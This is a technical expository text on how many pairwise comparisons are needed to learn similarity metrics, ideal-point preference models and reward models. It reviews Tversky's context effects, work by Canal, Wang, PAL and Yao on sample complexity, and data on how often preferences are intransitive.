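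The other questions in a session can also provide context. Tversky asked people to rate the similarity of neighbouring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland or Brazil and Uruguay. Average ratings were higher when a person's list mixed European and American pairs than when every pair came from one continent, because a shared continent is less noticeable when every country on the list shares it. Answers in a long session therefore depend on the rest of the session, and pooling sessions with different mixtures of items can combine answers that reflect different metrics.

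*Similarity in Context* reports a still sharper conflict with premise 1. Its participants reliably judged a target to be more similar to A than to B, to B than to C, and to C than to A. No three distances from the target can produce this cycle, because A would have to be closer to the target than itself. Dropping symmetry or the triangle inequality doesn't help, because the contradiction depends on neither.

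However, some effects that look like context can be explained without changing the weights. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people might pair a tomato with milk when the third object is a table, but milk with wine when it is wine. Fixed similarities allow both choices if milk is more similar to wine than to a tomato. The noise ceiling applies to any function of the three photographs, so on random triplets, accounting for every effect of the third object could add at most about four percentage points to the 66-dimensional model's accuracy. Tversky, by contrast, chose items with closely matched options, where a change of weights could change the choice.

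### Nearest neighbours

Premise 2 limits how many items can share a nearest neighbour, regardless of the fitting method. Suppose items lie in a plane and A is the nearest neighbour of both B and C. Then B and C are at least as far from each other as either is from A, so the angle between them at A is at least 60 degrees. At most six items can therefore have A as their nearest neighbour, or five if there are no ties. On a line, the limit is two. For a Mahalanobis distance, the limit depends on the rank r, not on p.

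Tversky, Rinott and Newman developed a finer statistic in *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*. They count how many items have a given item as their nearest neighbour, square that count, and average the squares over all the items. For a large random sample on a line, the average is 1.5. If one item among 21 is the nearest neighbour of the other 20, the average is about 19.

In *Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Psychological Spaces*, Tversky and Hutchinson (1986) applied this kind of test to 100 published sets of similarity data. Most of the perceptual data, on stimuli such as colours and sounds, were compatible with random samples from a Euclidean space. Many of the conceptual data were not, especially when the items included a category name. People judge "fruit" to be closer to apple, plum and mango than these are to one another, so "fruit" is the nearest neighbour of many fruits.

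This is strong evidence against maps in two or three dimensions, which psychologists often drew at the time. It is much weaker evidence against 66 dimensions, where very many directions can all be more than 60 degrees apart. The worst case also does not arise in THINGS, because the dataset contains photographs of particular objects and no category names.

### What the geometric replies cost

One way to save the geometry is to add a bias, a single number for each item that makes it seem similar to everything. Tversky's own alternative to distance turns out to be a model of this kind. In his contrast model, items a and b have feature sets A and B, the function f measures how salient a set of features is, and

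s(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A).

Shared features raise similarity and distinctive features lower it. If α is greater than β, the distinctive features of a, the subject of the comparison, count for more, which produces the asymmetry between countries. Now suppose that salience simply adds up over features. Then f(A − B) = f(A) − f(A ∩ B), and

s(a, b) = (θ + α + β)f(A ∩ B) − αf(A) − βf(B).

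The first term is symmetric, and if we code each feature as 1 or 0, it is a weighted dot product of two feature vectors. The other terms are biases. With θ = 0 and α = β = 1, −s is a squared Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal M.

In a triplet comparison, the head item's bias cancels and only the biases of the two candidates matter. The biases add n parameters if every item has its own, or p if each bias is a weighted sum of the item's features. With p = 4,096 and r = 10, the second option raises the total from about 41,000 to 45,000. The difference g remains linear in the unknowns, so the fitting problem remains convex. SPoSE includes a bias without extra parameters, because uᵀv = ½(|u|² + |v|² − |u − v|²), which makes objects with long vectors more similar to everything. When Zheng and colleagues used plain distances instead, their predictions became slightly worse.

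A bias can also explain why "fruit" is the nearest neighbour of so many fruits. But it cannot explain the faces or the cycles, because it stays the same whatever the other options are.

In the distance-density model, which Krumhansl proposed in 1978, similarity does depend on the set of items. *Similarity and the Density Hypothesis* describes the similarity of two objects as depending on the distance between them and on how many other objects lie near each. A simple version of the model adds a multiple of the density around each object to the distance, so it needs only two more parameters and a rule for measuring density. But the density depends on M, so the difference g is no longer linear in M, and the convex method and its guarantee do not carry over directly.

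The most flexible reply lets the weights change with the context. In context c, the metric becomes

M_c = LᵀD_cL,

where D_c is a diagonal matrix of r non-negative weights. The r directions remain the same, and each context adds r parameters. With r = 10, a thousand contexts add 10,000 to the original 41,000. That is still a manageable number if the developer knows which context applies to which answer. *Similarity in Context* explains its cycles by weights of this kind, which shift with each comparison.

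The question people are asked can sometimes set the context for their similarity judgements. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* had people judge the same 190 objects separately by appearance, by concept and by the settings in which they occur. If the three kinds of judgement share directions, a system needs to learn those directions once and a set of weights for each kind, but if they share none, it needs to learn three full metrics, which takes three times as many comparisons.

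When nobody states the context, the system has to infer it from the items shown. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) does this for odd-one-out questions with an additional context image, and finds that using the context brings a network's answers closer to people's. A fixed rule that computes the weights from the items shown may need few parameters. Without such a rule, every question could have its own ten weights, so each yes-or-no answer would add ten unknowns and no number of comparisons would be enough to learn them.

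## Preference comparisons with a hidden ideal point

Someone who says which of two mugs they prefer compares both with a standard that nobody else can see, so premise 3 is false for preference comparisons. The theory can still apply if the hidden standard is a point in feature space, because a system can then learn that point along with M, although each new person adds more unknowns to learn.

### The ideal-point model

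The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed a model in 1950 in which each person has an ideal point u, a list of p numbers describing the item they would like best, whether or not it exists. Of two items, they prefer the one closer to u.

Let x and y be the feature vectors of items B and C, and let g be the squared distance from u to C minus the squared distance from u to B, so that a positive g favours B. Then

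g = (y − u)ᵀM(y − u) − (x − u)ᵀM(x − u) = yᵀMy − xᵀMx − 2(y − x)ᵀMu.

The term uᵀMu appears in both distances and cancels. The last term is awkward because it multiplies two unknowns, M and u, which makes the fitting problem non-convex. The remedy is to treat their product as an unknown in its own right. With v = −2Mu,

g = yᵀMy − xᵀMx + (y − x)ᵀv,

which is linear in M and v. The learner can therefore fit both by convex optimisation, as with triplets, and work out u afterwards.

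Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, were the first to learn an unknown metric and an unknown ideal point together for a single person. Most earlier work had assumed ordinary straight-line distance, which rules out, for example, a shoe buyer whose favourite material depends on the price. Their algorithm eliminates the ideal point u from the equations, fits the metric M, and then solves for u. It can then alternate between fitting M and solving for u to refine both.

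They also prove that the comparisons determine u only if M has full rank. Otherwise, the part of u in the directions to which M gives no weight can be anything. This doesn't affect predictions. If someone judges mugs by height alone, for example, changing the glaze of their ideal mug in the model doesn't change which mugs it predicts they will prefer. When M has low rank r, v must be a combination of M's r directions, so it has r unknown numbers instead of p.

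### Sharing the cost of the metric

Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, extend the model to K people who share M but have their own ideal points. They begin with an idealised case in which every answer gives the exact value of g, as if people could report how much closer one item is than the other. Each answer is then one linear equation. M has p(p + 1)/2 unknown entries and each person's v has p, so identifying all of them takes at least

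p(p + 1)/2 + pK

answers in total. At least p of these have to come from each person, because nobody else's answers depend on that person's v. Canal and colleagues construct a list of questions that achieves the minimum for almost any items.

For p = 4,096 and 1,000 people, this comes to about 12,500 answers each, or 35 hours at ten seconds per answer. Recruiting more people reduces the number of answers each must contribute to learning M, but the total per person never falls below 4,096, or about 11 hours. With hidden ideal points, a thousand answers from a hundred people are not equivalent to a thousand from one person, even if everyone shares the same metric, which contradicts Premise 4.

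Identifying M also requires at least p(p + 1)/2 + p + 1 items, or about 8.4 million. M enters g through yᵀMy − xᵀMx and through v, which is unknown and different for each person. Each item therefore contributes only one number about M, xᵀMx, and v can absorb part of it. Triplets can identify a full-rank M with 8,194 items because the head item changes from one question to the next, whereas a person's ideal point stays fixed. Collecting millions of items is feasible when they are responses generated by a language model, but not when they are products in a shop.

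Real answers are noisy choices, not exact measurements. For a full-rank M, Canal and colleagues prove that on the order of p² + pK comparisons, divided by ε², are enough for an excess risk of ε, up to logarithmic factors. For a low-rank M, they put all the unknowns side by side in one matrix with p rows and p + K columns,

[M v₁ v₂ … v_K].

Every column is a combination of the same r directions, so the whole matrix has rank r. They limit its nuclear norm and obtain, for isotropic Gaussian items and ideal points,

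excess risk = Õ(√((rp + rK)/m)),

where Õ hides logarithmic factors. The term rp is the familiar cost of the metric, and rK is the cost of locating K people in r dimensions. If there are enough people to share the first cost, each has to give on the order of r/ε² answers. With r = 10 and ε = 0.1 that is 1,000 answers, before constants.

The proof requires the number of people, K, to be of order p², which is 16.8 million here, because the general bound contains a term of order 1/√K that must shrink to the size of 1/p before the formula holds. Canal and colleagues believe that K of order p should be enough. Their low-rank guarantee for recovering M itself still assumes about p²/2 items.

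In simulations with 10 features, rank 1, 100 items and 10 people, limiting the nuclear norm of the combined matrix gave the best predictions. Limiting the nuclear norm of M alone did worse, possibly because it doesn't push people's vectors v into the same few directions. Fitting a separate metric for each person did poorly.

### Colour preferences

Canal and colleagues also tested the model on an existing set of colour preferences, in which 48 people each compared every pair of 37 colours in both orders, giving 1,332 answers per person. The three features of a colour are its coordinates in CIELAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness, one from red to green and one from blue to yellow. In each of 30 random splits, the algorithm learned from up to 300 answers per person and predicted the other 1,032.

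Learning only the ideal points, with M fixed at the identity, gave markedly worse predictions than learning M as well. The identity gives straight-line distance in CIELAB, whose designers intended equal distances to look like equal differences in colour. The learned metric gave by far the most weight to lightness. A metric of how alike colours look can therefore predict preferences poorly, even when the ideal-point model fits reasonably well. For the same reason, we cannot infer the rank of a preference metric from the 66 dimensions found in judgements about photographs of objects.

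The shared metric predicted slightly better than separate metrics when each person had answered fewer than 20 questions, but the separate metrics did better after many answers. With three features, a person's own metric and ideal point have only nine unknowns, so 300 answers are plenty to estimate them. The result suggests that the 48 people did not all use the same metric, and that sharing one helped mainly by reducing the number of unknowns. When training used all 300 answers, more than a fifth of the test questions repeated a training question with the colours in reverse order, which may have favoured the more flexible separate metrics. Three features are too few to test whether low rank helps.

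### Why a bigger crowd may not help

Few people would answer 4,096 questions. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, prove that a developer who asks each person far fewer generally cannot learn M, even without trying to find anyone's ideal point. If each person gives p or fewer answers about items in general position, every full-rank metric matrix fits all the answers perfectly, even with infinitely many people.

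Here, general position means that the differences y − x for any p compared pairs are linearly independent, as long as the pairs do not form a loop. Almost every finite set of items has this property.

The proof takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose that M and v produced one person's answers, and choose any other full-rank metric matrix M′. To reproduce the answers with M′, we need a vector v′ that satisfies

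(y − x)ᵀv′ = (y − x)ᵀv + yᵀ(M − M′)y − xᵀ(M − M′)x

for every question. The right side is a fixed number, and the left side is linear in the p unknown entries of v′. With at most p questions and linearly independent differences, these equations always have a solution. If some questions form a loop, such as B against C, C against D and D against B, both sides add up to zero around the loop, so its last equation follows from the others. Because M′ has full rank, we can solve v′ = −2M′u′ for an ideal point u′. We can then do the same for the next person, who has their own v′. Each person adds at most p equations and exactly p new unknowns.

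The mugs from the first section give an example with two features. Mug A is at (0, 0), B at (1, 3) and C at (2, 1). One person gives height and glaze equal weight and has an ideal point of (1, 1). Another gives glaze half the weight of height and has an ideal point of (1.3, 0.3).

| Squared distance from the ideal point | Equal weights | Glaze at half weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mug A | 2 | 1.735 |
| Mug B | 4 | 3.735 |
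| Mug C | 1 | 0.735 |

All three distances differ by 0.265 between the two people, so both have the same value of g for every pair. Even exact measurements of these values would not reveal which metric produced them.

Wang and colleagues prove the theorem for exact measurements, the most favourable case for the learner. It also applies to noisy choices, because their probabilities depend only on g. If each person gives one more answer, for a total of p + 1 well-chosen exact answers, each person contributes one equation about M. About 8.4 million people answering 4,097 questions each could then determine M.

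### What a low-rank metric would change

The theorem assumes that M and M′ have full rank, and the proof depends on this. If M′ has lower rank, the vector v′ that solves the equations may not correspond to any ideal point.

The first person in the mug example likes C best, then A, then B. This person cannot be judging by height alone. The heights of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, and since B is between the other two, it cannot be the farthest from any ideal height. Two choices, C over A and A over B, are therefore enough to rule out the height-only metric. The impossibility theorem allows two answers per person when p = 2, but those answers can still rule out a metric of rank 1.

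In general, a rank-r metric leaves each person with only r unknown numbers, so any answers beyond the first r can provide information about M. Wang and colleagues do not analyse this case, but their algebra also applies to it. With r or fewer answers per person, almost every rank-r metric fits the answers, so the threshold falls from p to r. The table gives the minimum average number of exact answers per person when p = 4,096, for a full-rank M and for an M of rank 10. The right-hand column divides the number of unknowns by the number of people.

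| People | Full-rank M | Rank-10 M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,394,752 | 40,925 |
| 1,000 | 12,487 | 51 |
| 100,000 | 4,180 | 10.4 |

Low rank therefore matters more for preferences than for triplets. In both cases it reduces the total number of answers, which a developer can divide among as many people as necessary. For preferences, it also reduces the minimum number of answers needed from each person, which recruiting more people cannot do. The right-hand column has the same form as the prediction bound by Canal and colleagues, r + rp/K answers per person. But having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee that the solution is unique or that a practical algorithm will find it. The learner also has to assume low rank, because otherwise full-rank alternatives still fit the answers.

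A person's metric is more likely to be nearly low-rank than exactly so. Suppose that glaze has a weight of 0.01 instead of zero. A metric with these weights has full rank, so by the theorem it can reproduce the first person's values of g, but only if the ideal glaze is about −68, while the three mugs range from 0 to 3. The theorem places no limit on ideal points, but a developer who is willing to assume that people's ideal mugs roughly resemble real mugs could reject this metric. In this example, assuming plausible ideal points can partly replace assuming exact low rank.

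### Items that fall into categories

Wang and colleagues get around their own theorem by assuming structure in the items, without requiring M to have low rank. Suppose that many items lie in subspaces of low dimension q, perhaps one for each product category. These items are not in general position, because at most q of the differences between items in a subspace can be linearly independent.

For example, suppose every mug in one section of a shop has the same glaze as mug A. A customer's ideal mug may be much darker, but their choices in this section depend only on height. The customer chooses as if their ideal point were at a certain height within the section. Wang and colleagues call this point a phantom ideal point and prove that one exists for every person and every subspace. It has q unknown coordinates rather than p.

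Their algorithm works in two stages. First, it learns a small q by q metric matrix Q for each subspace, using the method of Canal and colleagues. With exact measurements, this takes q + 1 answers from each of q(q + 1)/2 people. Then it combines the small matrices. If the columns of E are perpendicular unit vectors that span a subspace, then

EᵀME = Q,

which gives up to q(q + 1)/2 linear equations about M. Enough different subspaces determine M completely.

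With p = 4,096 and q = 10, each person answers only 11 questions about a subspace. But each subspace supplies at most 55 of the 8.4 million equations needed, so the algorithm requires at least 153,000 subspaces. If 55 people answer questions about each subspace, the total is about 92 million answers, compared with 12.5 million when 1,000 people work through the original problem. Few shops have enough categories to supply that many subspaces, and a developer would need some other source of subspaces for a language model's responses.

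For noisy choices, Wang and colleagues bound the final error in M. Suppose there are h subspaces, each estimate of Q has an error of at most ε, and the average of each estimate over repeated samples is within γ of the truth. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in M, measured in the Frobenius norm, is at most a constant times

(γ√h + εp√log(2p/δ)) / σ.

Here σ is larger when the subspaces cover the space of possible matrices more evenly. Random errors in different subspaces partly cancel, but biases may all be in the same direction, so γ has its own term. The bound on ε² for a single subspace is of order √((q² + Kq)/m), where K people give m answers in total. If each person gives t answers, this approaches √(q/t) as the number of people grows, so the guarantee can keep improving only if each person answers more questions. In practice, few answers per person were enough.

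The experiments used artificial data with 10 features, 80 random one-dimensional subspaces (at least 55 are necessary) and a random full-rank metric. In results averaged over 30 runs, two noisy answers per person were enough to recover M well when enough people answered about each subspace. Recovery was still good when the items lay near the subspaces rather than exactly in them, but it got worse as the items spread farther from them. The algorithm also did well when it assumed the wrong amount of noise, so premise 3's requirement of a known link function seems less important than the hidden ideal point. Wang and colleagues have not tested whether real items form suitable subspaces.

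### PAL: ideal points for language and image models

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) applies ideal points to the responses of AI models. The method, whose name is short for "pluralistic alignment", is designed to learn how people differ instead of treating their disagreements as noise. A neural network f maps features from an existing language or image model into a space where distances should match human judgements. If f is linear, with f(x) = Ax, this is the model of Canal and colleagues with M = AᵀA.

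PAL reduces the number of unknowns per person by restricting where ideal points can be. It learns J prototype points that everyone shares, and each person's ideal point is a weighted average of them. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so each person has J − 1 unknowns. The impossibility theorem does not apply, because its proof requires that each person's ideal point can be placed anywhere.

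This version of the model, PAL-A, uses the same ideal point for every prompt. In PAL-B, the ideal depends on the prompt, because a good answer to a medical question has different qualities from a good limerick. Each prototype is a function that turns a prompt into a vector, and the model averages these vectors using the person's weights. A response's score is the inner product of its transformed features with this average.

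Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, the published version, prove two bounds for PAL-A with a linear f and random items. For people in the training data, the excess risk is at most of order

√((p² + pJ + JK)/m),

up to logarithms. Once K is at least of order p², each person has to give only on the order of J answers, divided by ε², instead of p. But with p = 4,096 and only 1,000 people, the p² term alone comes to about 17,000 answers each before division by ε². The theorem limits the Frobenius norm of M and does not exploit low rank, so prototypes make people cheaper to learn but leave the cost of the metric as it was. For a new person who gives t answers, the error has one part of order √(J/t) and another, of order √((p² + pJ²)/K), that depends on how many people took part in training.

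The experiments show that a few comparisons from each new person can be enough when people differ in a simple way. One experiment used pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and simulated readers. A majority of the readers always preferred the longer summary, and a minority always preferred the shorter one. A version of PAL-B with two prototypes predicted 92.8% of choices by readers in the training data and, after 10 answers from each new reader, 91.6% of choices by new readers. The best competing method was a personalised form of direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward function. It reached 91.1% for known readers but only about 55% for new ones, because it treats all new readers alike and so cannot predict the choices of both groups. PAL also had about 6.3 billion fewer parameters.

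These readers differed only in whether they liked length, so a single weight described each of them almost completely. The 2024 version of PAL instead used the choices of the workers who had compared the summaries, and adding prototypes barely improved accuracy. For known workers, accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

Chen and colleagues trained PAL-B on top of CLIP-H, a network that represents images and text in the same feature space. They tested it on people's choices between generated images, excluding any overlap with earlier training data. PAL-B predicted 70.5% of the choices correctly, compared with 68.0% for PickScore, an established reward model. PAL-B had 6.3 million trainable parameters, while PickScore had 986 million. This difference reduces computation only in training, because PAL-B still has to run the full CLIP-H network to obtain its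 features.

Chen and colleagues report that PAL can beat the earlier models even with one prototype, so this result is not evidence that prototypes capture real differences between people. The data contained little disagreement to capture, since Chen and colleagues found conflicting choices in only 5.6% of the training pairs that different people had labelled in the first version of the image dataset. The raters had followed a rubric, which encourages everyone to apply the same criteria. When the researchers created disagreement by adding colour filters, with one simulated group preferring red tones and the other blue, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a single shared reward function.

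Restricting each person's ideal point to a weighted average of prototypes lets the model learn new people from fewer comparisons, but it excludes anyone whose ideal lies outside the prototypes' range. If the prototypes are mugs with heights of 1 and 3, the model cannot represent someone whose ideal height is 5, however many questions that person answers. Chen and colleagues suggest adding prototypes as new people arrive, but they leave this to future work.

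## How a reward function differs from a metric

In the ideal-point model, people prefer items closer to their ideal, so the model needs a metric to measure that distance. Most reward models for language models only assign each response a score, without an ideal point or a matrix M. A developer who only wants to predict choices may therefore not need to learn a metric, and may need far fewer comparisons.

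### Three models of one choice

Let x and y again be the feature vectors of items B and C, with a positive g in favour of B. A linear reward has one weight per feature, collected in a vector θ, and gives B the score θᵀx. Then

g = θᵀ(x − y).

In the ideal-point model, g = yᵀMy − xᵀMx + (y − x)ᵀv, so the learner needs the matrix M as well as the p numbers in v.

General preference models do without scores. The one that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* turns each response into a short vector and computes g from the two vectors. If these vectors are linear in the features, the model reduces to

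g = xᵀWy,

where W is skew-symmetric, meaning that each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal. Swapping the two items then reverses the sign of g. Unlike a score, this formula allows cycles. Suppose that there are two features, that W has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and that three items lie on a circle of radius 1, a third of a turn apart. Under the logistic link, each item beats the next about 70% of the time, all the way round.

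| Model | Unknowns | p = 4,096 | p = 4,096, matrix of rank 10 | Allows cycles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward | p | 4,096 | no matrix | No |
| Ideal point and metric | p(p + 1)/2 + p | 8,394,752 | 40,925 | No |
| General preference | p(p − 1)/2 | 8,386,560 | 40,905 | Yes |

In all three models g is linear in the unknowns, so the convex fitting method for triplets works for them too.

The two matrix models have almost the same number of unknowns but use them differently. The ideal-point model is still a reward function, because it scores each item by minus its squared distance from the ideal, and preferences based on scores cannot form a cycle. Its extra parameters let it represent a person who likes a feature only up to a point, which a linear reward cannot do. If mugs differ only in height, a linear reward ranks either the tallest or the shortest first. A linear reward is the limit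 of an ideal-point model as the ideal moves infinitely far away and M shrinks. It is also a general preference model with a W of rank 2, provided that one feature equals 1 for every item.

If the developer already knows M, the quadratic part of g is a known number for each pair, and only v is left to learn. The ideal-point model then becomes a linear reward with a known offset and p unknowns, or r unknowns if M has rank r. The developer could therefore learn M once from similarity judgements and then learn only ten numbers per person. This works only if people use the same metric for similarity and for preference, which the colour experiment by Canal and colleagues gave a reason to doubt.

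A linear reward doesn't determine a metric either, because it ranks items without fixing how similar they are. With θ = (1, 1), mug B at (1, 3) and a new mug at (3, 1) both score 4, although one is dark and the other tall. The squared difference in reward is a Mahalanobis distance with the rank-1 matrix M = θθᵀ, but it puts the two mugs at distance zero. A shop could use θ to predict which mugs a customer will buy, but not to find mugs that look like the last one they bought.

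### The error of a linear reward

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved how fast the error of such a score falls. In their setting every item has its own unknown quality, which amounts to a linear reward with a separate feature for each item, so p is the number of items. They measure error as the squared gap between the learned and true score differences, averaged over the compared pairs. Maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the observed answers most probable, brings this error down to order p/m. No method has a better worst case, except by a constant factor. The same order holds for linear rewards over known features.

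The p/m rate is easiest to derive when people give numerical answers with noise of variance 1. The noise in m answers is a point in m dimensions, but a linear reward has only p weights, so the noise can affect the fit in only p of those dimensions. That part of the noise has an average squared length of p, and dividing by m gives p/m. Yes-or-no answers carry less information, but Shah and colleagues show that they change only the constant, as long as the differences in score stay bounded. Without a bound, the worst-case error is infinite, for the same reason that the guarantee for recovering M weakens when answers are nearly unanimous.

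### When only a few features matter

Suppose that only k of the p weights are nonzero. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, give the minimax rate for this case as

(k/m) log(p/k).

Ignoring constants, with p = 4,096 and k = 50, k log(p/k) is about 220, roughly a nineteenth of the 4,096 for a reward that may use every feature.

Yao and colleagues derive the upper bound for a learner that tries every set of k features and keeps the best fit. The learned reward and the true one together use at most 2k features. If these features were known in advance, the squared error would be of order k/m. Because they are not, the guarantee has to hold for every possible set at once. The logarithm of the number of sets is of order k log(p/k), which gives the rate.

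Like the lower bound for triplets, this one relies on a large set of possible true rewards that m answers are not enough to distinguish. The rewards are k-sparse vectors, any two of which differ in at least k/2 places. For p = 4,096 and k = 50, the construction guarantees about 14 billion of them. The proof as printed also rotates the vectors to fit the data, which generally makes them no longer sparse, so it works only when features are uncorrelated across the compared pairs. However, the same rate is standard in sparse linear regression.

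Trying every set of 50 features is impractical, as it is with sparse matrices, so the usual substitute is the Lasso penalty. The Lasso's squared error is of order (k/m) log p if the features are not too strongly correlated. In the example, k log p is 416, less than twice the minimax figure, whereas fast algorithms for a sparse matrix may need on the order of k² answers.

The constants are again large. For the Bradley–Terry model with reward differences of at most 1, they multiply the number of comparisons by about 1,280. Guaranteeing a squared error of 0.01 with 95% confidence then takes about 29 million comparisons, compared with 22,000 from the formula without the constants.

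Yao and colleagues also tested the penalty on rm-static, a set of 76,300 human comparisons of chatbot responses. They kept the p = 2,048 features from the language model Llama-3.2-1B fixed and learned only the weights. The penalty raised accuracy on new comparisons by at least 3 percentage points. The learned reward used 92 features (about 4.5%) with 800 training comparisons and 154 (about 7.5%) with 3,200.

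This growth makes it doubtful that a small, fixed k exists. The penalty weakens as data accumulate, so a reward with a few large weights and many small ones would produce the same growth. Sparsity, unlike rank, also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating all the feature vectors turns a sparse θ into a dense one but leaves the rank of M unchanged. The individual numbers inside a language model need not correspond to anything a person cares about.

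When Yao and colleagues trained the whole network, the penalty raised the same model's accuracy from 66.8% to 67.7%. Those figures use the best of 13 penalty strengths, so some of the gain may be luck.

### Squared error and excess risk

The p/m rate for linear rewards is for squared error in g, averaged over the pairs that people have already compared, whereas the √(rp/m) rate for metrics is for excess risk on new questions. The two rates therefore can't be compared directly, even though p/m looks much better.

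Under logarithmic loss with the logistic link, the excess risk on a set of questions is at most one eighth of the squared error in g on those questions, so a squared error of order p/m implies an excess risk of order p/m. To reach an excess risk of 0.01, learning the linear reward takes on the order of p/0.01 comparisons, or 410,000. The bound for a rank-10 metric gives rp/0.01², or 410 million.

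A metric has about 41,000 unknowns and a linear reward has 4,096, which accounts for a factor of 10 in this gap. The other factor of 100 comes from the proofs, because the analysis of linear rewards uses the curvature of the loss and the analysis of triplets does not. Baldin and Berthet's 1/m rate for a low-rank matrix suggests that the slower rate may not be inherent to metrics. The numbers of unknowns are a fairer comparison than the full gap.

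### How many comparisons developers have

Public preference datasets range from thousands of comparisons to millions. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used human datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs, and derived another 15 million pairs from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous language models.

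The table shows the size of each dataset divided by the number of unknowns in a linear reward and, separately, in a rank-10 ideal-point model for one person, both with p = 4,096.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Per unknown, linear reward | Per unknown, rank-10 ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest human set in *WorldPM* | 7,000 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| rm-static | 76,300 | 19 | 1.9 |
| Skywork collection, used by Zhang and colleagues | 80,000 | 20 | 2.0 |
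| Chatbot Arena, April to July 2025 | 135,634 | 33 | 3.3 |
| Largest human set in *WorldPM* | 800,000 | 195 | 20 |
| Long answers, Jahan and colleagues | 1.3 million | 317 | 32 |
| Chatbot Arena, April 2023 to August 2024 | 1.8 million | 439 | 44 |
| StackExchange pairs in *WorldPM* | 15 million | 3,662 | 367 |

A typical dataset is large enough to estimate a linear reward over fixed features, but borderline for estimating a rank-10 metric. A full metric has 8.4 million unknowns, and only the StackExchange dataset has more pairs than that.

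The largest datasets also contain the least direct evidence. Most of the 1.3 million comparisons of long answers come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the compilers count a comment as preferred if it appeared later than another and still has a higher score, even though possibly no one compared the two. Several pairs often share a question, so they are not independent.

### When the features change during training

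Developers usually train the whole network on the comparisons, not just a final layer of weights. The features then change during training, so p is no longer the number of unknowns. The largest *WorldPM* model has 72 billion parameters, about 4,800 for every StackExchange pair, so a bound of the form p/m that counted all of them would be useless. Such models can still learn because they start from features a language model learned from text, but none of the bounds above measures how much those features help.

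Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit that holds however the developer trains the reward model. It concerns the quality of the responses that a system picks using the learned reward. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Since m comparisons involve at most 2m responses, and only a fraction q of responses suits a given prompt, the average gain over an uninformed choice is at most

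σ√(2 log(1 + 2qm)).

This is roughly how far the best of 2qm draws lies above the mean. The number of features doesn't appear, because in this model the system learns nothing from a comparison about any other response. Using a linear reward instead means assuming that every answer is informative about every item.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained all the parameters of smaller models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 comparisons per prompt, and used each model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. In the main experiment, a curve based on √(log m), where m is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gain. Curves based on log m and √m explained 99.0% and 80.3%. The experiment hardly distinguishes the first two curves, but it shows steeply diminishing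 returns. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log m) grows by only 40%.

In *WorldPM*, scaling depends on what the test measures. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, loss fell as a power of the number of StackExchange pairs. On questions with a correct answer, larger models improved on more of the tests than smaller ones did. Tests of subjective preference, including human votes from Chatbot Arena, showed no clear trend. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of these tests reward stylistic features, such as length, and that the model becomes more neutral toward style as it trains. More comparisons from one group may therefore not help predict another group's preferences, whatever the dimension of the features.

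The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, which no smooth rate in m would predict. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports smooth power laws for another family of reward models, but in model size and computation rather than m.

### How often preferences are intransitive

Any reward function, linear or not, implies transitive preferences. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) defines several degrees of transitivity for noisy choices. Suppose people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that they also choose A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that they choose A over C at least as often as they choose A over B and at least as often as they choose B over C. The Bradley–Terry model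 always satisfies the strong form.

Clear violations of the weak form seem to be rare. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review that found little evidence of them but plenty of violations of the strong form. Cycles are also uncommon in studies of individuals. Someone who answered three comparisons by flipping a coin would produce a cycle 25% of the time. In *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, 6.1% of participants produced a cycle in one series of choices between health outcomes and 8.1% in another. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, 8% of trios of motives were intransitive. The rate was 2.6% when the same people ordered ages, heights and weights, which have a true order, so carelessness probably explains some of the 8%. A related study, *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, found an average of 4%, with no violations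 from about 60% of participants.

In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), more than 90% of the pooled strict preferences between documents were transitive, but transitivity held only 32% of the time in trios with at least two ties. Differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. AI judges also make intransitive judgments, at rates of 4.7% to 15.3% among the models Jahan and colleagues tested.

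Violations of the strong form of transitivity can make a reward model rank items wrongly even when the preferences contain no cycle. Xing gives an example in which the true order is A, B, C. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%, perhaps because the flaw in C is easier to notice next to B. The majority is right about every pair, but no set of scores gives these three probabilities. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model ranks B above A because B's large win over C raises B's score too much.

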